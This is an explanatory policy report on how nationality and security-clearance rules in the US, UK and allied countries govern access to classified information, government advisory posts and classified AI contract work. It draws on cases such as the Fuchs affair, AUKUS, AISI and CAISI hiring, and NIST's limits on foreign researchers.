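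Official advice sometimes makes allied clearances sound more interchangeable than they are. The Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How do I get security clearances for my employees?* tells Canadian firms that a Canadian clearance is "the same as" one from the US Department of War. That is reasonable shorthand for a firm in Canada seeking Pentagon contracts, since the two governments deal with each other directly. But it would mislead a Canadian engineer looking for a job in California, who could use a Canadian clearance only to support an application for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA).

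### How a cleared ally reaches American secrets

Allied officials do see American secrets, often at a higher level than an LAA allows. The usual route has four steps:

1. The person's own government clears them for a job. British departments, for example, require SC or DV for posts that involve certain classified material from other countries.
2. That government gives the United States a security assurance, an official confirmation of the person's identity and clearance level.
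3. The person takes up an agreed post. A liaison officer represents their own government at an American organisation. An exchange officer fills a job inside the American organisation and works under its supervision.
4. American disclosure officials decide what the holder of that post may see. The person also needs a work-related reason to see each item.

DCSA sets out a similar procedure for foreign nationals at American companies with NATO contracts. The NATO contracting authority first writes a letter confirming that the person needs a clearance for the contract. DCSA then verifies the clearance with the person's government, even if the person already has a certificate. Once DCSA has confirmed it, someone must submit a visit request for every site on the letter. The resulting access covers only NATO information for that contract.

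Markings on a document show which countries may receive it. A document marked "REL TO USA, GBR" is releasable to Britain, and one marked "FVEY" is releasable to all five countries. A document marked "NOFORN" ("not releasable to foreign nationals") cannot be released even to citizens of allied countries.

A British exchange officer with the highest British clearance therefore cannot read a NOFORN document, even if an American at the next desk wrote it and the subject is central to their joint work. The restriction is based on nationality, so a higher clearance would not help. To share the information, the agency that produced it would have to change the marking or write a version without the sensitive details.

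The NOFORN marking could be especially awkward for AI work. If an agency trains a model on thousands of intelligence reports and some are marked NOFORN, the model might reproduce the restricted material. Officials would have good reason to deny allied staff access to the whole model, even if almost all the training data came from shared sources. An agency that wants allied evaluators to test a model would do better to separate the NOFORN data from the rest before training.

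America's allies have similar markings. Only Australian citizens may see information marked Australian Eyes Only (AUSTEO). When there is a business need to share it, the agency that produced it can replace the marking with a less restrictive one or prepare a sanitised version. New Zealand's GCSB goes further and requires agencies to keep foreign nationals, including those on secondment, off any system that holds New Zealand Eyes Only information, even if technical controls would hide that information from them.

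New Zealand also bars its foreign staff from information not marked as releasable to their own country. Citizens of other countries therefore cannot use an ally's generous clearance rules to get around American restrictions. For example, an Indian citizen with a New Zealand clearance cannot read an American report released only to the Five Eyes.

Canadian departments sometimes grant a clearance with conditions, for instance when they still have doubts about a person. They may then need a foreign government's written consent before showing the person that government's classified information. So even a Canadian citizen with a Canadian clearance may be unable to see American material that their colleagues use.

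The same principle can apply to Americans. When NATO employs US citizens directly, they represent NATO and can see only the American classified information that the United States has authorised for release to NATO. Their citizenship does not give them the wider access they might have in an American government job.

### A British official who joins an American lab

*A British official works on AI security in London. She holds Enhanced Developed Vetting, a level above DV that the government uses for a very small number of posts. Her department sends her to an American agency as an exchange officer, where she reads Top Secret reports that are releasable to Britain. After two years she resigns and moves to California to work for a frontier lab on a temporary visa.*

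A British national on an exchange post loses access to American secrets when she leaves the post, because the British government has no further reason to vouch for her and she no longer has a role with her American hosts. She must still protect what she has read, so she cannot tell her new employer about it.

She cannot take her British clearance to the lab either, because her department required it for a job she no longer does. Canadian rules similarly require a department to deactivate a clearance when an employee leaves, and normally allow it to be reactivated only within a year. MPI treats a clearance as lapsed as soon as the employee leaves. If the British official returns to sensitive work in Britain soon enough, a new sponsor may be able to use her earlier vetting.

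She does not need a clearance for the lab's ordinary research, although export law treats her as a foreign person. If the lab wins a classified contract, she needs a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), and her record should help her application. Until she gets one, she can't open even a Confidential file, even if she was reading Top Secret intelligence three months earlier.

Her character is the same, but no government now answers for her conduct, and a private employer cannot offer the same assurance. While she was on exchange, British officials supervised her career, had a duty to report problems and could recall her. They also had a strong interest in preventing a leak that would damage their own access to American intelligence.

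This is a good reason to end her automatic access, but a weaker reason to disregard years of vetting. Australia's system shows that a government can check an ally's clearance with the agency that issued it and use the result. American officials could do the same for former allied staff who apply for LAAs, and still decide separately what each person may see.

The lab might also be able to employ her in London. If its British office had a contract with the British government, the government could sponsor her again and give her access to the secrets the contract required. That might include American information released to Britain for the purpose. She could then see material in the London office that she could not see at the company's headquarters.

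### How Britain lost access to nuclear secrets

Allied access also depends on politics. President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec in 1943 to work together on the atomic bomb. Under that agreement, British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. About two dozen of them worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it.

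Congress ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain by passing the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which limited the sharing of nuclear information and made no exception for Britain. Many members of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreement when they voted. British scientists lost access to a programme they had helped create, including later work that built on their own.

The United States had signed the UKUSA agreement five months earlier. Cooperation on code-breaking continued, but nuclear weapons cooperation largely stopped. A country can therefore be one of America's closest intelligence partners and lack access to a technology that Congress considers too important to share.

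Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. In 1958, Congress amended the law to allow closer cooperation with allies that had made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July and resumed exchanging weapons information. The agreement remains in force, and a 2024 amendment removed its expiry date.

Britain still built nuclear weapons, but the cut-off made it spend years and a great deal of money repeating work that the Americans had already done. The 1958 amendment then gave Britain access to American weapon designs because it had succeeded alone. Canada, which had also taken part in the wartime project but did not build a bomb, never gained comparable access.

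#### What the Fuchs case shows

The best-known argument against relying on allied vetting is the case of Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and became a British subject in 1942. He went to the United States with the British mission in 1943 and later worked at Los Alamos. He confessed in January 1950.

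American officials had accepted Britain's assurance that Fuchs was reliable. British security officers had received reports that he was a communist but let him work on the project because they thought the evidence was weak and his skills were valuable. The case shows the main weakness of a system of assurances, which is that every government relying on another's judgement may repeat its mistakes.

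The case is much weaker evidence for a citizenship rule. Fuchs was already a British citizen when he arrived in the United States, so requiring Britain to send only its own citizens would not have stopped him. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, were born in New York.

Nobody in Washington knew about Fuchs's spying until years after the 1946 cut-off, which people sometimes blame on him. The arrest of another British physicist, Alan Nunn May, in March 1946 strengthened the case for secrecy while Congress was debating the law. Fuchs's arrest came later, during talks about restoring nuclear cooperation, and helped to end them.

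### What the AUKUS exemption changes

Since September 2024, section 126.7 of the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) has removed the need for a State Department export licence for many transfers of military technology among the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The exemption supports AUKUS, the security partnership that the three countries formed in 2021. Canada has an older, separate exemption, while New Zealand has no equivalent.

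Section 126.7 applies only when:

- the transfer stays within the territory of the three countries, subject to limited exceptions;
- the sender and the recipient are both eligible;
- the item is not on a list of excluded technologies;
- the parties follow the usual security rules if the item is classified.

American companies are eligible if they have registered with the State Department and are not barred from exporting. British and Australian organisations must become "authorised users". They apply through their own government, which vets them, and the State Department must also accept them.

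The AUKUS exemption mainly benefits organisations, such as a British defence company that develops software with an American partner, and their employees. A British passport does not make someone an authorised user. A British engineer on a work visa at a lab in California is still a foreign person under the ITAR, and her employer cannot assume from her nationality that the exemption covers her.

Dual nationality has long been a problem under the ITAR because American officials consider all of a person's nationalities. A British company might need additional permission to give American technology to an engineer who is also a citizen of another country.

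A companion rule in section 126.18 now allows dual nationals with British or Australian citizenship to receive defence items, including classified ones, without separate State Department approval. They must be authorised users or work for one, and hold a clearance equivalent to Secret or higher from the British, Australian or US government. They must also be in one of those three countries or serving in its armed forces.

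In these cases, American officials accept that an ally has already considered the person's other nationality. They rely on allied vetting more than they do under the LAA rules, which still require a full American investigation of an applicant with a British clearance. But the AUKUS rules concern export licences and do not make a foreign national eligible for an American clearance.

### Is sharing becoming wider or narrower?

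In 2025 and 2026, governments cooperated more publicly on AI risks, but several decisions made it harder for individuals to gain access or for officials to share information on particular subjects.

In June 2026, the heads of the allies' cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about AI, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Six officials signed it, because the United States was represented by both the NSA and its civilian cyber security agency. They expected frontier models to transform cyber attack and defence within months. They advised organisations to:

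- reduce unnecessary access and connections to their systems;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support;
- strengthen controls on who can use critical systems;
- rehearse their response to an attack.

The officials called their partnership "deep and transparent" and said that sharing information about cyber threats was critical to their collective security. The statement is good evidence that the agencies agree about the danger, but it was public advice to business leaders that gave foreign researchers no new access and did not mention clearances. Security ministers from the five countries also discussed AI threats in Sydney that August (Deccan Chronicle, *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*, 2026).

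In June 2026, the United States joined the British and Canadian governments in warning about AI. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models that same month made no exception for allied citizens, so the United States treated British and Canadian researchers as foreign persons.

Some restrictions apply to a single subject. In August 2025, CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had ordered agencies to mark intelligence about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations NOFORN. In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed that American strikes on them were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio disputed that report. Both cases show that default sharing can stop quickly when governments disagree, though neither suggests that the alliance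 is collapsing.

Canada closed new Top Secret clearances to non-citizens in 2025. It also widened its use of polygraph tests, partly to meet international security agreements, according to the Department of National Defence. Closer cooperation can therefore lead to stricter vetting at home, because each country wants its partners to trust the people who handle their secrets.

Australia has opened its armed forces to more foreign nationals. Permanent residents from New Zealand could apply from July 2024, and those from the United States, Britain and Canada from January 2025, along with others whose backgrounds Australia can check. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), applicants must have lived in Australia for the past year and must not have served in a foreign military in the past two years. Recruits must later apply for Australian citizenship.

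The Australian scheme resembles the earlier American idea of "expedited citizenship for service". Both governments preferred to make useful foreigners citizens rather than give them lasting access as foreigners. For an allied AI researcher who wants a career in classified American work, naturalisation is still more dependable than relying on Five Eyes membership.

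## Who may advise the British and American governments on AI

The British government can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work on AI. The American government keeps most of the equivalent jobs for its own citizens, including some that need no security clearance.

Each government has a body that tests frontier models, often before release, and advises officials on what the models can do. Britain launched the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

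### What the two bodies require of applicants

CAISI employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, which uses a newer acronym for the centre. None of the centre's teams was hiring when NIST last updated the page, on 30 September 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute can hire "almost all nationalities" for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules. Only some roles need national security vetting.

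Individual job notices vary more than these general statements suggest. The table below compares three notices from the AI Security Institute (*Misuse Red Team*, *Workstream Lead* and *Chief Research Officer*) with two that NIST issued for CAISI.

| Post | Who may apply | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| AISI red-team researcher, who attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses | Any nationality | Baseline checks before starting; a strong preference for people eligible for a counter-terrorist check |
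| AISI workstream lead, who runs a research team | UK, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, and some European and Turkish nationals; no visa sponsorship | Security Check (SC) |
| AISI Chief Research Officer, who leads the institute with its director | A wide range of nationalities, with special approval where necessary | Whatever vetting the role requires |
| CAISI cyber expert | US citizens | Must already hold a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) |
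| CAISI partnerships manager, who deals with frontier labs | US citizens | None among the listed conditions |

The baseline checks, which are standard for British government staff, cover identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal record. They are not a security clearance. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes requires clearance as well. Its *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* post required Security Check (SC) clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting (DV), the level for Top Secret work.

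AISI's restrictions do not rise steadily with seniority. A foreign researcher outside the listed groups could apply to join a red team or to help lead the whole institute as Chief Research Officer, but could not apply under that notice to run one of its research teams. The Chief Research Officer advises ministers and the national security community, so that post is hardly less sensitive than running a research team. AISI seems to have used different appointment routes for different recruitment campaigns.

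NIST advertised the CAISI cyber post under a fast-track hiring power for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, but considered only people who already had a Top Secret clearance and SCI access, because the job requires access to classified intelligence from the start. Nobody can get a clearance without a sponsor, so even a highly skilled American security researcher who had never done government work could not apply.

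### Britain's civil service nationality rules

British law bans "aliens" from the civil service unless an exception applies. An alien here is anyone without British, Irish or Commonwealth citizenship, except for a small group called British protected persons. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, which sets out the rules as revised in August 2023, traces the ban to the Act of Settlement of 1700 and a law of 1919.

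The rules reflect Britain's imperial history much more than its current intelligence alliances, so an Indian, Nigerian or Canadian citizen is eligible for most posts, subject to immigration law, while an American is classed as an alien. This is awkward for AISI, which recruits from American AI companies.

There are three exceptions to the ban:

- jobs outside the United Kingdom, mainly for local staff in embassies;
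- posts for certain European and Turkish nationals and their relatives, most of whom had rights in Britain before the end of 2020;
- posts covered by an aliens' certificate.

A department can issue an aliens' certificate for a particular person if no suitably qualified UK national is available, or if the person has exceptional qualifications or experience. It can also issue one for a class of jobs when too few qualified UK nationals are readily available. The Minister for the Civil Service must consent. Certificates last five years and the department can renew them. The Cabinet Office reports them to Parliament each year.

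The test for an individual aliens' certificate is much easier to meet than the one for an American Limited Access Authorization (LAA). A British department can rely on the applicant's exceptional ability alone, whereas an American contractor must also show that no suitable citizen is readily available. But the certificate only permits employment and does not give the holder access to secrets.

AISI offers foreign candidates for Chief Research Officer an "alternative appointment route" but does not say what it is. It is probably an aliens' certificate, because no other exception would cover an American or Chinese citizen working in London.

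#### Posts reserved for UK nationals

About 75 percent of UK civil service posts are open to Commonwealth and European Economic Area citizens, according to the Cabinet Office's *Nationality rules*. The government reserves the rest for UK nationals because those posts require "special allegiance" to the state. A foreign national cannot hold a reserved post, even with a certificate.

All jobs in the three main intelligence and security agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) are reserved. For other sensitive posts, ministers have a choice. They may reserve a post that involves:

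- work in Defence Intelligence;
- access to information from the intelligence agencies;
- access to other information that could damage national security or endanger citizens if someone misused it;
- border control or immigration decisions.

A post that involves sensitive information is not automatically closed to foreign nationals, because ministers must first decide that reserving it for British nationals is necessary. Dual nationals can usually hold a reserved post if one of their nationalities is British, but departments may add conditions about residence or a parent's nationality.

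An AISI job could be reserved for UK nationals if it involves regularly reading GCHQ reports, but the importance of the subject would not be enough to reserve a job testing models on public data. The workstream leads' posts require SC clearance but are not reserved.

#### Permission to skip open competition

AISI also needed permission to recruit faster than the civil service normally does. The British civil service usually hires through fair and open competition. In 2024, AISI told the regulator that leading AI specialists were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, a pilot of "class approvals".

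These let AISI appoint a small number of specialists without open competition, as long as the jobs and interviews met agreed conditions. After monitoring the results, the Commission increased the number AISI could appoint and let other organisations use the same method.

Class approvals do not override the nationality rules or vetting. A foreign specialist may therefore need an aliens' certificate, a visa, a clearance and permission to skip open competition, and one refusal can stop the appointment.

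#### How long a newcomer must wait for vetting

For many foreign recruits, residence is a greater obstacle to clearance than nationality. AISI advises applicants that counter-terrorist checks and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence in the United Kingdom, and that DV usually requires ten. Other departments often ask for five years for SC.

A researcher who moves from California to London could start a technical job after the baseline checks, qualify for Security Check (SC) clearance two years later, and qualify for Developed Vetting (DV) eight years after that. She could become a British citizen in the meantime, usually after about six years, but she still could not take a post reserved for UK nationals if it required DV. A British citizen who had spent the past decade at an American lab might face a similar delay.

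#### How many foreign staff are there?

AISI does not publish its staff's nationalities. Its parent department employed 18 civil servants on Skilled Worker visas in February 2026, according to the written answer to Parliament *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (Lloyd, 2026). In March, Murray (2026) told Parliament that 55 of the department's staff held a visa of any kind that allowed them to work.

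AISI had more than 100 technical staff by June. Even if it employed every visa holder in the department, a large share of them must have been British or had another right to work, such as settled status. AISI accepts almost all nationalities, but this seems to have added only a modest number of foreign specialists to a mainly local workforce.

The government has since scrapped the department, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August. The nationality rules apply across the civil service, so the reorganisation did not change them.

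Official biographies often omit advisers' nationalities. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* describes Leung as AISI's chief technology officer. The Rhodes Trust's *Jade Leung* records that she won a Rhodes scholarship for New Zealand in 2016. Neither states her citizenship, but a New Zealander would not need an aliens' certificate.

The clearest example of a foreign adviser is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in AI. In 2023 he joined the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor. The director of GCHQ, one of Britain's most senior intelligence officials, was also on the board, but membership did not give Bengio her access to classified information.

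### American limits on hiring and paying non-citizens

Two separate rules keep most foreign nationals out of American government jobs, and neither depends on whether the job involves secrets.

Executive Order 11935, which President Gerald Ford signed in September 1976, normally limits jobs in the competitive service to US citizens and people who owe permanent allegiance to the United States, such as American Samoans. The competitive service is the part of the civil service that hires through open competition.

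Ford was responding to a Supreme Court defeat. Five Chinese residents of San Francisco had challenged a similar ban by the Civil Service Commission, which then ran federal hiring. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, the Court ruled in June 1976 that the Commission could not justify such a broad ban by citing foreign policy interests outside its responsibility. The Court did not decide whether the President could impose the same ban, and Ford imposed it three months later. Lower courts have upheld his order.

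The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which now oversees federal hiring, can allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement when they make the service more efficient. In practice, an agency must show that it could not find a qualified citizen. A person hired this way does not gain the usual right to move to other competitive jobs.

The excepted service, which includes many specialist and temporary posts, is outside Ford's order. Agencies can fill these posts without a full competition, but a second rule still applies. Congress includes a clause in its annual spending laws that bars agencies from paying most non-citizens who work in the continental United States. Recent versions allow payment to:

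- US citizens and others who owe allegiance to the United States;
- permanent residents who are seeking citizenship;
- refugees and people with asylum who have declared that they intend to become permanent residents and then citizens.

The clause has exceptions for existing employees, international broadcasters, temporary translators and emergency field workers hired for up to 60 days. None of these would cover an AI evaluator on a work visa. A permanent resident who applies for citizenship as soon as the law allows could be paid in an excepted post.

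The annual defence spending law exempts the Pentagon's staff from the pay limit. This helps explain how the Naval Research Laboratory could hire foreign scientists whom it had to keep away from classified research. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and has no such exemption.

CAISI's citizenship requirement therefore reflects general federal hiring law more than a judgement about how secret its work is. The centre could try to use the exceptions to hire a permanent resident with rare skills, but it has chosen to advertise a simpler rule, which also means staff can seek clearances later.

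### Other ways to advise the American government

The government can also get advice from people outside its permanent workforce. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how agencies could bring in specialists during an AI emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model. It finds that even the faster hiring methods usually take three to six months.

A special government employee is someone an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. The status mainly determines which ethics rules apply, and the agency still needs legal authority to appoint the person. Special government employees can keep a salary from an outside employer, which makes the arrangement attractive to lab staff. A foreign national who receives government pay must still meet the conditions in the annual spending law.

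Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, non-profit research organisation or state government can lend an employee to a federal agency. For-profit companies cannot take part, so employees of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google are ineligible. A secondee can stay on the university's payroll, which may avoid the restrictions on federal pay for non-citizens, but the agency must be willing to accept a non-citizen.

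Contractors offer more flexibility. The law does not generally require a contractor's staff to be citizens if their work is unclassified, although a particular contract may. An agency can also agree terms with several firms in advance and order work as needed. Specialists whom the Institute for Law & AI interviewed estimated that placing an order took weeks, or at most one to two months, once the main contract was in place.

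Federal advisory committees study a subject and make recommendations, usually after public meetings. The law governing them has no general citizenship requirement, but committees whose members need access to classified information have one in effect. The Commerce Department's technical advisory committees on export controls, for example, require members to hold a Secret clearance, so foreign nationals cannot join.

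A person can testify to Congress, or respond to an agency's public request for comments, without becoming an employee or accepting payment. Bengio testified on these terms in July 2023, when he spoke about AI regulation to a Senate subcommittee.

| Route | Is it open to a foreign national? | What information can they reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive service job | Rarely; OPM must allow it and the spending law must permit payment | Unclassified agency information |
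| Excepted service job | Yes, if the spending law permits payment and the agency agrees | Unclassified agency information |
| Special government employee | On the same terms as an excepted job; an unpaid appointment may avoid the pay limit | Unclassified information needed for the task |
| Advisory committee member | Usually, unless the committee requires citizenship or a clearance | Mostly papers that the public can also see |
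| University secondee | Possibly, if the agency agrees | Unclassified agency information |
| Guest researcher at NIST | Yes, subject to NIST's reviews and time limits | Unclassified research, within export law |
| Contractor's employee | Yes, unless the contract requires citizens | Unclassified project information |
| Unpaid witness | Yes | Public information and what they already know |

None of these routes gives a foreign national a clearance, so access to classified information would still require a Limited Access Authorization. Export law may also limit what an agency or contractor can share.

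Citizens who want to advise the government face other barriers. Federal employees, including special government employees, commit a crime if they take part in matters that directly affect their finances without a waiver. Many lab employees hold shares or options in their company, so the people who best understand its models may have to stay out of decisions about those models. The Institute for Law & AI also found that rules on past drug use could exclude or discourage some specialists.

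British politicians have also worried about financial conflicts of interest, which a nationality rule cannot prevent. In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, could chair a public research funding body while working for Anthropic.

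### NIST's limits on foreign researchers

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited specialists to help through options including guest researcher arrangements, federal jobs and non-profit collaborations. Guest research would seem to be the easiest route for a foreign scientist, but within weeks NIST began restricting how long foreign researchers could stay at the agency.

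Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (12 February 2026) was the first public account of the cap, which would limit non-citizens to three years at NIST. Graduate students could previously stay for a whole doctorate, which typically takes five to seven years in the sciences.

The fullest account is Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), from 27 February. A senior NIST official had confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February, according to several researchers who worked there. They also reported that:

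- the three years would include time that people had already spent at NIST;
- reviews would start in late March with a "high-risk" group, people from Russia, China, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and North Korea;
- people from "medium-risk" countries would have their reviews in the autumn;
- Australians, Britons, Canadians and New Zealanders would come last, by the end of the year;
- the policy would cover permanent residents.

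NIST had about 3,360 employees and 4,140 visiting associates at its two main sites. Researchers estimated that several hundred of them were foreign nationals. The University of Colorado Boulder and the University of Maryland together had 33 international students at NIST. Maryland also had 20 postdoctoral researchers and 11 senior scientists whom the limits would affect.

Almost all the people who spoke to Physics Today were anonymous, and NIST scientists had seen nothing in writing about the policy. But NIST had brought forward the end dates of foreign researchers' agreements in its databases, and some supervisors had told people that their permission to work there would expire on 31 March.

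On 19 February 2026, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, Democrats on the House Science Committee, asked NIST to stop the changes until Congress could consider whether they were necessary. They requested a briefing by 25 February and had received no reply by the end of that day. In its first public statement, NIST described the policy as a way to safeguard American science but did not address its effect on researchers, Boulder Reporting Lab found.

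Managers told scientists on 24 February that the decisions were not final. NIST later stopped changing agreements but did not restore the original dates on those it had already changed, according to Boulder Reporting Lab. Some foreign researchers had decided to leave anyway.

So far, the damage seems to be mainly to physics and quantum research, and there is no public evidence that CAISI lost anyone. A three-year limit would not prevent most AI collaborations, which can be much shorter. The uncertainty is a bigger deterrent, since a specialist with other offers has little reason to accept a place that NIST might withdraw.

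Unlike export law, the policy treats permanent residents like other foreign nationals. If the aim is to stop sensitive technology from leaking, a fixed time limit is a crude tool, because it would remove a trusted Canadian student near the end of a project while allowing a riskier newcomer to start one.

### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

President Donald Trump ordered a new source of outside advice on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum directs military, intelligence and other national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It covers the following subjects, among others:

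- quicker purchase of the most advanced models from several suppliers;
- contract terms that stop companies from disabling or changing an AI system without the government's approval;
- an updated Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons;
- standard methods for testing AI systems;
- help for AI companies with security, including the vetting of their staff.

NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum from President Joe Biden's administration. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former officials Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the change. Horowitz sees more continuity than the White House's criticism of Biden suggests. Nguyen points to a shift in testing. Biden's approach relied on NIST, a civilian agency, while Trump's gives the national security agencies a larger role.

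That shift could affect foreign specialists more than the memorandum's section on recruitment does. A national security agency is more likely than NIST to test a model in a classified setting, where most staff must be cleared citizens.

Section 5(b) gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of specialists from outside government. They would support federal work on AI and national security when needed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls them top experts.

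The memorandum sets no citizenship or clearance condition for the reserve. It also does not specify the number of members, their pay, the legal power to appoint them or how the government would call them up. OPM does not appear to have published membership rules since. A classified annex was due within 90 days of the memorandum, so there may be unpublished conditions.

The memorandum states no citizenship condition, but it requires agencies to follow existing law, so the usual limits on hiring, pay and classified access still apply to foreign nationals. In theory, OPM could admit foreign members for unpaid or contract work on unclassified problems. Admitting only citizens would be easier, because they could help with any task once cleared.

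The Institute for Law & AI proposed a similar reserve seven months earlier. Its members would be special government employees with clearances, and would train together before a crisis. The institute estimated that a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and Top Secret with SCI access takes from six months to more than a year. Vetting would therefore have to begin before an attack for the reserve to be of much use.

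The Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested" and identifies clearance delays as a practical problem. OPM could reduce this problem by having one group of cleared citizens for classified emergencies and another, open to foreign nationals, for problems that specialists can study on an ordinary laptop. Many AI failures would belong in the second category, at least at first, because a flaw in a widely used commercial model is not automatically classified, even if the Pentagon is worried about it.

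### Advice without secret information

Governments can get detailed advice on AI from people who have seen no classified information. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned after hosting the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides its secretariat.

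About 100 specialists contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated members of an advisory panel, which commented on drafts, but the independent writers decided what to include. A second edition followed in February 2026.

The writers review published research on what AI systems can do, the risks they create and how to reduce those risks. Because this research is public, the writers do not need clearances and readers can check their sources. Using published research also made it possible to include a nominee from China, who could not have taken part in a report based on American or British intelligence.

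Relying on public evidence can mean missing results that companies have not yet released. Shortly before the first edition appeared, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them after the writing was finished. A security clearance would not have helped, because the missing information belonged to a company. AISI's access to unreleased models is more useful for learning about such advances early.

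Geoffrey Irving's work at AISI shows how much government advice can rest on unclassified research. He led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining in April 2024, and later became AISI's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes spending most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. He also advised on evaluations and diplomacy. A specialist can do much of this work with access to models, published research and colleagues in government.

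### What a clearance adds and what a citizenship rule costs

An adviser without a clearance may misjudge a threat because the best evidence is secret. Public research might suggest that hackers gain little from a new model, while intercepted messages show a foreign agency using it successfully. Officials might be unable to tell the adviser why they disagree. The adviser may also misjudge tests of whether a model can help build a weapon when the real designs are classified.

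There is a strong reason to require a clearance for jobs like CAISI's cyber post. The person in that post has to compare AI test results with the methods real adversaries use, and someone without a clearance could do only part of the work.

The Institute for Law & AI found that most of the relevant expertise is outside government and that a significant share of America's AI experts are not citizens, so a citizens-only pool excludes people who could give useful advice. Nobody has published a reliable count of them. Their exclusion will matter most in new specialisms, where only a few people may understand a technique and the best of them may be on a work visa.

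Officials can partly make up for an adviser's lack of access by removing secret details from a question or asking a cleared colleague to compare the adviser's conclusions with the intelligence. Missing expertise is harder to make up for, because officials may not know which question to ask or recognise a poor answer. This is a reason to set the requirement for each post separately, as Britain does. It also makes it hard to see how requiring CAISI's partnerships manager to be a citizen improves security if the job involves no secrets.

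One weakness of Britain's system is that its baseline checks reveal little about foreign pressure or divided loyalties. AISI's red-team researchers can start work after these checks and learn how to defeat the safeguards of unreleased models, knowledge that would be valuable to a hostile government even though it may not be classified. Restricting these jobs to British citizens would not fix this, because British recruits can start after the same checks. AISI would do better to vet everyone with that access more closely, and to pay for extra enquiries abroad when a good candidate has only recently arrived in Britain.

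## Who may sit on the board of an AI lab that does classified work

No American law requires the directors of an AI company to be US citizens. Citizenship matters once the company seeks a facility clearance, the government's decision that it may do classified work. Even then, a foreign national can usually stay on the board if the company keeps them away from classified matters, but cannot normally chair it or run the company.

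### Boards of companies without a facility clearance

Congress has set citizenship rules for boards in a few industries. An American airline's president and at least two-thirds of its directors must be US citizens, and national banks face a similar rule. Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and many other American companies, requires directors to be people but has no citizenship or residence requirement.

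Export law can still limit what a foreign director sees. A lab can send a French director its accounts and hiring plans, but it may need a licence before it puts controlled technical details in the board papers.

Investment law can affect how a foreign director gets a board seat. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury Department, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. *Control*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes board representation among the ways a foreign investor can control a company, even if the investor never uses that power. CFIUS can also review some smaller investments that come with a board seat.

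CFIUS examines transactions, not the nationality of each director. It would have nothing to review if American shareholders elected a British scientist to a lab's board, but it might if a foreign fund bought shares in the lab and gained the right to appoint the same scientist.

### Which officers need a clearance

A lab cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The lab must also:

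- exist under American law and be located in the United States;
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct;
- employ enough cleared people to run its security programme;
- be free of foreign influence strong enough to make the clearance inconsistent with the national interest;
- have three senior officials who hold clearances themselves.

The first of the three is the senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the company's operations. According to a DCSA (2024) briefing for small businesses, this person is typically the chief executive or president. The facility security officer runs the day-to-day protection of classified information. The insider threat official runs a programme to detect employees who might leak secrets or do other harm. One person can hold more than one of these posts.

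The senior management official, the facility security officer and the insider threat program senior official must all be US citizens, except in rare circumstances, and need a clearance at the same level as the company's. Under the *Procedures* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the senior management official cannot delegate accountability to a subordinate. A lab with a foreign chief executive therefore cannot meet the citizenship requirement by naming an American deputy as senior management official.

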